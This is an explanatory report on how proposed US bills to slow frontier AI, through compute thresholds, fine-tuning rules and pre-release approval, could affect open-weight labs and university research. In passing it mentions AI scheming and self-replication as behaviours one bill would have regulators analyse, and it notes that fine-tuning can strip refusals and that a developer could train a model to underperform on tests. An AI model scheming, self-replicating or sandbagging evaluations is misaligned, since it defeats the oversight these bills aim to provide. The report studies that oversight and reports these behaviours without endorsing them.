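# How bills to slow frontier AI could affect open-source and academic research

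## The bills, open-weight models and academic AI research

Between September 2025 and December 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several bills that would slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, or have the government watch for early signs of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. The sponsors mostly had in mind the few large companies that build frontier models and spend enormous sums on the computation. Rep. Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored one of the bills, described it as "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

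Some of the pressure for such laws came from the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement titled Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. In September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

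Many people in universities, nonprofits and small firms also train, study and adapt AI models, and many of them start from a model that somebody else has published. Laws written for the largest developers could affect their work too.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. When a user types a question, the program converts the text to numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment (a token) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Almost everything the model can do depends on the values of the weights.

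Those values come from training. The weights start out random. The developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over and over, across trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

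where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations go into making the prediction and about four into working out the correction. A small model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the bills use training compute, or spending on AI development, to decide whom they cover.

People can use a finished model through a company's service or by downloading it. With a service, the weights stay on the company's servers. The user sends text and gets text back, and the company can log or filter the exchange, close the account, or replace the model overnight. With a download, the user has the weights, and the publisher doesn't see what the user does with them. The user can examine and change the numbers inside the model as it runs, and can keep the same version indefinitely. The 7-billion-weight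 model above takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which a good home computer can handle, but the largest downloadable models need a server full of specialized chips.

A publisher can't take back weights once it has released them. It can remove the file from its own website, but existing copies keep working, and anyone who has one can make more. A license may forbid certain uses, but the publisher has to find the user before it can enforce it. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Because copies remain available, a scientist can rerun a five-year-old experiment on exactly the same model, but a government that discovers a danger after release can't have the model switched off everywhere.

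An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models as open source, including the training text and intermediate versions. Meta published its Llama models without their training data, so they are open-weight, although the company and much of the press called them open source. With the weights alone, a researcher can test a model's behavior and study its internals, but can't trace a false claim to the training documents behind it or check whether test questions were in the training text.

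Two techniques account for much of what people do with published models. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to produce a derivative model, usually with far less compute than the original training. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 200,000 times less than the original training run. Fine-tuning can teach a model Welsh or radiology, and it can also remove the refusals the original developer trained into it.

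Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Because it doesn't require the other model's weights, it works even on models available only through a service. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and fine-tune the smallest LLaMA on them. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The word has taken on a hostile sense in Congress, where the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill on 23 July to help AI companies share information about "distillation attacks from foreign adversaries".

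### Who works with open models

Open laboratories are companies, nonprofits or university groups that publish the weights of the models they train. Examples include Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and the Allen Institute. A typical frontier company keeps the weights of its best models secret and sells access by the token. An open laboratory gives up that control and most of that income to gain wide use, outside improvements or reputation, or, if it is a nonprofit, to serve its mission. Some companies do both. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its strongest ones closed.

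University researchers rarely have the money to train a large model, so they mostly study models that others trained. They look for the internal structures behind a behavior, test whether a safety method survives an attack, or measure how much training text a model has memorized. Frontier companies also do this work on their own systems and decide which results to publish. Academic groups publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, but others can do so only if they can get the same model.

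Developers who modify released models are the largest group and the hardest to describe. They include startups, hospital IT departments, government agencies and hobbyists. They fine-tune a model for a particular language or trade, compress it to run on a phone, or install it on their own machines because their data isn't allowed to leave the premises. Unlike a frontier company, which chooses what goes into its model from the start, these developers inherit someone else's choices and often don't know what the training data contained. They tend to have small budgets and no legal staff, and many share their modified models freely online.

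### The bills

Five proposals matter most here, and none of them is law. Their measures include publishing information, government approval, limits on growth, and monitoring for particular dangers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares three of the five bills. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The three bills differ considerably in other ways.

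The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on publication and audits. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Developers would have to publish model cards (standard descriptions of a model and its tests), keep risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. According to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

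There are now two versions of the FRONTIER Act. The July bill would create what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office called a uniform national standard, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. Even the revision contains no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

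The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors of AI developers, rather than government staff to run the tests.

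The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, about two weeks later, a discussion draft, which is text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet binding safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

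The same draft is the first federal bill to try to limit the speed of AI progress itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

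The two remaining bills would have the government look for warning signs. Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, well before the others. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program for the most powerful systems, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The bill's stated aim is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight", according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

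Within 360 days the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan must analyze behaviors including self-replication, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and the ability to automate AI development, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki. The department would have to assess whether systems could reach superintelligence, and could propose anything from technical standards to nationalization, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

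The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is much narrower. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to create more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Reps. George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) want CAISI to track how well AI systems conduct AI research on their own. CAISI could ask developers that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, including estimates of how much work their systems complete without human review. Whitesides's office did not date its announcement, but the text refers to July events as "last month", which suggests it was published in August 2026.

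| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan, Franklin, Peters, Houchin, Subramanyam | 23 July 2026 | In House committees; Trahan has issued a revised version without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | 3 December 2026 | Newly announced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline 19 November 2026; draft about two weeks later | Discussion draft |
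| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; not enacted |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides, Harrigan | Probably August 2026 | Introduced in the House; not enacted |

Other members have proposed blunter measures. Sen. Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, and Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a similar bill in the House.

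The bills may not pass. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September to demand a vote on their bill, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, as Hashim and colleagues note. The sponsors may well change the wording when they do.

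### Direct and indirect effects

If a university or small company fits a law's definition of a regulated developer, it has the same duties as any other developer in that category, even if the sponsors didn't intend to cover it. The official summary of the July FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model. The compute total includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification". The exact wording therefore matters a great deal to anyone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model, even if the fine-tuning itself costs almost nothing.

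A law can also affect people it doesn't regulate by removing something they depend on. For example, a company that planned to publish the weights of its next model might keep them private because approval would take too long or because it fears lawsuits over what strangers might do with them. A university group that had planned to study the model would then be unable to do so. Researchers could also lose research access to a company's service, or be turned away by a cloud provider that drops small customers to avoid paperwork. Some indirect effects could be welcome. A rule that makes companies publish test results and incident reports would give outside researchers information that they can't get today.

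Anyone can look for direct effects in a bill's definitions, and a sponsor can often remove an unwanted one by redrafting a sentence. Estimating indirect effects requires predicting what publishers, cloud providers and funders would do under the law and comparing it with what they would have done anyway. Some companies, for example, were already keeping their best weights private before any of these bills existed.

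## Which developers the bills cover

Any bill that puts duties on AI developers needs a coverage threshold, which is a level of compute, revenue or spending above which the duties apply. American lawmakers have mostly started from compute, counting a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told companies to report larger training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the California, New York and Illinois laws all use the same number, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

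Several of the laws then use revenue or spending to pick out the developers that get heavier duties.

| Law or bill | Training compute (operations) | Money | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text: all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | No test | Compute alone is enough |
| FRONTIER Act: large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million, and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | All three together |
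| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion, and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | All three together |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ | No test | Compute alone is enough |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers only | Compute alone for basic duties, both for heavier ones |
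| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers only | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | A revenue test, for large developers only | As in California |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | More than 10²³ (Commission guideline) | No test | Compute, plus the ability to generate text, images or video |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | No test | Compute alone creates a presumption, which the developer can contest |

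The July bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. A developer has to exceed both thresholds to move up a tier, so a startup that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $20 million would stay in the lowest tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would have to publish a transparency report when it released a model and tell the government about serious incidents. The large tier adds a published safety framework and a yearly audit, and the very large tier adds continuing assessment by an independent verification organization. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies are in the top tier.

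Legislators add revenue tests mainly to spare small companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold for large developers to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups. The committee (2025) recorded that the bill's sponsors later raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

However, revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build if investors or donors fund it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. It would have exempted a laboratory that had billions from investors but nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion before it had a product. The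 FRONTIER Act closed part of this loophole by dropping the revenue requirement from the lowest tier, which also means that a nonprofit can't rely on low revenue to stay outside the law.

Sponsors of the newest bills have so far described the developers they target without giving figures. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act outline as a set of rules for "frontier labs", and the news release for the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the "most advanced" AI development. These two bills and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may not use the July numbers, so the calculations below apply only to the laws and bills in the table.

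### How close open models come to the line

The 6ND rule of thumb for training compute (C) is enough to place most published models. For one with 32 billion weights (N) and 6 trillion training tokens (D),

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about 1/87 of 10²⁶. The example uses roughly the figures the Allen Institute published for OLMo 2 32B, its largest open-source model of early 2025.

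The formula needs an adjustment for many of the largest open-weight models. These are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. The developer performs operations only on the weights in use, so N should be the number of active weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times too many, and would wrongly place the model more than halfway to the American threshold.

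| Model | Developer | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2% |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion of about 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.0% |
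| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 40 billion of 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

All six models are below 10²⁶, five of them by a factor of at least 14. Llama 3.1 is the oldest but comes closest because it is a dense network, which uses every weight for every token. The table stops at early 2026, and developers have released bigger models since. But a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active weights would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶, nearly six times as many as GLM-5 used.

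The EU sets a lower threshold, presuming systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. Apertus, a university project, used 63% of that amount, and Llama 3.1 used almost four times the threshold. All six models exceed the EU's 10²³ guideline for general-purpose models. American and European coverage therefore differs greatly for open laboratories, and a developer can't infer its status under one from its status under the other.

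The formula covers the main training run on text but not reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt many problems and then adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that succeeded. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per weight for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generated and learned from a trillion tokens this way, it would add around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of the original run. Some developers use far more. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as the original training. An open laboratory that did the same could double its total compute without making its model bigger.

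### Fine-tuning and distillation

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute total includes the compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't keep a model under the compute threshold by splitting its training into stages. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

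Coverage is less clear when one group trains a model and another modifies it. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a university laboratory fine-tunes it with 10²⁰ more. The modified model took more than 10²⁶ operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model. A separate definition determines whether the laboratory is a frontier developer. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". The laboratory is covered if the company's operations count toward its total, but it is a million times below the threshold if only its own do.

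The narrower reading seems better because every frontier model has, by definition, used more than 10²⁶ operations. The extra words about computing power would add nothing unless they referred to the developer's own use. California's SB 53 avoids most of the doubt because its test is whether the person used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Congress could copy that wording. Until it does, a cautious university lawyer has a reason to ask questions about a project that costs a few hundred dollars of computer time.

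The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, creates a more serious problem because it applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system above 10²⁶ for use in interstate or foreign commerce, according to the text published by ETO AGORA. The bill sets no minimum compute for the modification and doesn't define "substantially". As written, it could reach a graduate student who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model and posts the result. It could also reach a hospital that adapts a closed frontier model through the maker's own fine-tuning service, so the problem could arise even if nobody published the weights of a model above the threshold. Covered developers must hand over code, training data and other materials on request, but a fine-tuner may never have had the original data.

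Lawmakers have written clearer rules for modified models before. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the compute used to train Apertus. Either rule would exempt ordinary fine-tuning but cover a developer that trains a published model further on an industrial scale.

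Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that first offered a frontier model through its own service and later released the weights would probably have to publish a new transparency report. The bill uses "substantial modification" a second time, for significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, and lists releasing a weight as an example. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for what counts as substantial.

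These definitions mostly leave out distillation. Under the American texts in the table, a developer that distills a frontier model must count the operations used to train the new, smaller model, but not those used to train the frontier model. Nor does the FRONTIER Act mention the cost of generating the outputs. A lawyer could argue slightly more easily that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers distillation, because it defines computing power to include resources used to "run" AI models as well as train them. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

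The gap in the federal bills is convenient for a university group that distills a model to study it. It also means that the developer of a distilled model can have no duties under the bills even when the model has some of a frontier model's abilities.

### Nonprofits and university consortia

A nonprofit would come under the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act as soon as it trained a model above the threshold, however it was funded. It is less clear whether a nonprofit could reach the large tier. The bill defines AI spending in detail but doesn't define gross revenue, which leaves open whether a $500 million donation counts. Donated computing raises a similar question about spending, because the bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" and a laboratory may not have paid or incurred anything for computing it was given.

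A private research university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year, almost all of it unrelated to AI. That would easily meet the California law's $500 million revenue test, so the university could count as a large developer if it ever trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would cover it only if it also spent $1 billion on AI in three years, which no university does. Some laws explicitly exempt universities.

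To train such a model, a university would need someone else's machine, most likely a national supercomputer. A chip of the Nvidia H100 generation performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision most developers use, and a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 chips of this class. Running all of them without a break, it would have needed nearly two years to reach 10²⁶ operations. JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 such chips and could do it in four months. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At the same 40%, it would take about two weeks.

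No agency is likely to give one academic project all of such a machine for months while hundreds of other scientists wait to use it. But a government that wanted a public alternative to commercial models could do so, and a consortium building the model would then need to know which of its members was the developer. The FRONTIER Act refers to an "entity" and adds affiliates under common control, which doesn't describe a dozen universities and a national laboratory working together on a grant.

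### Will cheaper computing bring in ordinary research?

Critics of fixed thresholds often object that computing gets cheaper while the number in the law stays the same. A university may later be able to afford computing that only a giant company can afford today.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the final training run costs around $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. On the same assumptions, the Apertus run would have cost about $9 million. The price of computing would have to fall by a factor of 16 before a project with the Apertus budget could exceed 10²⁶ operations. If the price halves every two to two and a half years, roughly its recent pace, that would take eight to ten years.

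Two trends could bring academic projects under the bills sooner. Developers have been moving to lower-precision operations to save money, and the bills count each of these as a full operation even though it is cheaper to perform. Academic budgets may also grow, especially if governments decide to pay for public models.

The objection therefore describes the present poorly but is a reasonable warning about a permanent law. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. On the same price assumptions, a 10²⁶ run would by then cost between $12 million and $20 million, which a few academic consortia might just about be able to afford.

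A much lower threshold would affect researchers immediately. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and several universities, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 22 times that threshold. None of the federal bills in the table has a separate biology threshold. The FRONTIER Act would probably not cover a DNA model of any size, because such a model isn't designed for general output. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition has no such limit and would apply to any AI system above 10²⁶ operations.

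### Do the thresholds miss dangerous small models?

Other critics think the number is already too high, because small models can do serious harm. *Small models, big threats*, by RAND researcher Prateek Puri (2026), presents the most detailed evidence for this view. It defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion weights, small enough to run on cheap hardware.

Puri first measured how quickly small models were improving. He downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The size a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which would exaggerate the trend. Hugging Face also retired the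 leaderboard in 2025, so the models he measured are far behind those of December 2026.

Next, Puri estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need. He chose documented cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, and listed the texts, pictures and recordings an AI system would have to generate for each. One case was a network of automated accounts that posted between 50,000 and 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He measured how much computing each kind of output took on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip first sold in 2017. When the records didn't give details such as message length or image resolution, he ran simulations over a range of values.

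Most of the campaigns could have run on one V100 or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten V100s, which Puri says could be bought used for thousands of dollars, would have been enough for even the highest estimates. He concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out all of the campaigns successfully, though he expects they soon will if they can't already.

Puri also tested the effect of lowering the computing limits until they catch these uses. He measured the computing needed for five ordinary jobs: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam, and training a recommendation system. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A single academic biology experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of fake texts or images. Puri concludes that lowering the limits enough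 to catch the campaigns would significantly disrupt academic and business work.

Puri's result applies only indirectly to the bills. He compared the computing needed to carry out a campaign with the computing needed for everyday work, while the bills set a threshold for training a model. He did not test what would happen if Congress lowered that threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ or 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act also addresses a different kind of harm from most of his campaigns. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and voice-cloning fraud rarely causes harm on that scale. The better objection on this side is that a small model might one day help someone make a biological weapon. Puri raises this possibility and notes that designing a pathogen might take little compute, but his simulations don't cover it.

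He does show that the amount of computing can't distinguish harmful uses from ordinary ones when that amount is small. He suggests that governments instead test what models can do, but he admits that this requires expert staff and constantly updated tests, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

A practical advantage of using compute is that developers can estimate it with the formula above before training begins, so they can find out in an afternoon whether a law applies. A test of dangerous abilities requires a finished model and someone to run the test. If every developer had to run such a test to learn whether a law covered it, much of the burden would fall on universities and hobbyists. A high compute threshold exempts nearly all of them. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to examine first, but it is much less useful for judging which models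 are safe.

Both complaints result from gains in efficiency. Cheaper chips make it easier for harmless projects to reach 10²⁶ operations, while better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless projects but also more of the capable models, and lowering it would cover more of both.

### Who can change the numbers

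Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, considering improvements in algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill also directs the official to set each threshold so that it covers only the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But if a distilled model made with 10²⁴ operations turned out to be dangerous, the official could not lower a threshold to cover its developer, and Congress would have to act. This limit is a valuable protection for universities and small open laboratories, since no agency could bring them under the law by lowering a threshold.

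Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires the same votes and presidential signature as an ordinary law. The 10²⁶ threshold would therefore be fixed in practice, so small developers would be protected from a lower one but would not get a quick increase when computing gets cheaper.

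California also leaves changes to the definitions to its legislature. A state agency recommends updates each year, but the Assembly committee reported that the sponsors had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's law lets officials write rules.

The European Commission has the most freedom to change which models are covered. It can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or number of users. A developer like the Apertus team, at 63% of the threshold, therefore has to watch the Commission's decisions as well as its own compute.

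## Government approval before a model is released

Under pre-release approval, a government body decides when a developer can release a model, and the model stays private in the meantime. Reporting duties take time and money but leave that decision to the developer. Hashim and colleagues summarize the MONITOR Act's rule for advanced models as "approval required before one can be released". The SAFE AI Act draft would instead let the Commerce Secretary block a release, which can have the same effect. The Trump administration has been reviewing new models since June 2026 without either law.

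### The steps of a review

A developer first has to submit the model. A company with a closed model can give the evaluator an account on its service and keep the weights on its own machines. An open laboratory can hand over the weights, since it intends to publish them anyway, which lets the evaluator examine the model's internals or train it further.

The SAFE AI Act draft would require testing before even internal use. At a company, internal use starts at a fairly clear point, when the company gives a finished model to its own engineers, but a university group usually has no such point because its students run experiments on the model throughout training. If the final law treated those experiments as internal deployment, a group above the threshold would need a government test before it could study its own model.

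The evaluator then checks what the model can do, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network unaided. Independent verification organizations would do this under the MONITOR Act, and government staff would do it under the draft SAFE AI Act. In comments on a proposal called Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

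If the government hasn't made a decision after the tests, whether the developer can release the model depends on the type of rule. A licensing rule requires the developer to wait for approval, while a blocking power lets it go ahead unless an official stops it. American drug law uses both methods. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can start human trials 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency objects.

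The Democratic Governance proposal has the weakest rule of this kind. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. When the agency is short of staff, a deadline like this exposes the public to the risk of an unevaluated model, while a license with no deadline makes the developer wait.

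The proposals also differ in how much danger would justify stopping a model. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary could also block a release that "seems unacceptably dangerous", which gives officials much more discretion. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

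Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that uses the same figures but a stricter test. The government could stop a model only if the threat was imminent, and a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

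The word "imminent" in Anthropic's test would matter a great deal for open weights, because the harm from a published model may come a year later, after somebody has fine-tuned it or connected it to tools that didn't exist at release. On release day, a judge could find no imminent threat in a model that clearly posed a foreseeable one. The test would protect open laboratories well, but it would often be useless against the danger that most worries people about open weights.

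| Proposal | What can stop a release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The lack of an approval | The developer has to wait |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary | The developer can release a model that meets the standards |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | A government decision | The developer can release the model |
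| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A court order, on imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release the model |
| Democratic Governance of Frontier AI | Nothing, once CAISI has finished or missed its deadline | The developer can release the model after the deadline |

An official who is unsure about a model may prefer to approve it with conditions. A company with a closed model can limit it to selected customers, monitor how they use it, block certain requests, and widen access later. Few of these conditions would work for an open model, because anyone can copy the file.

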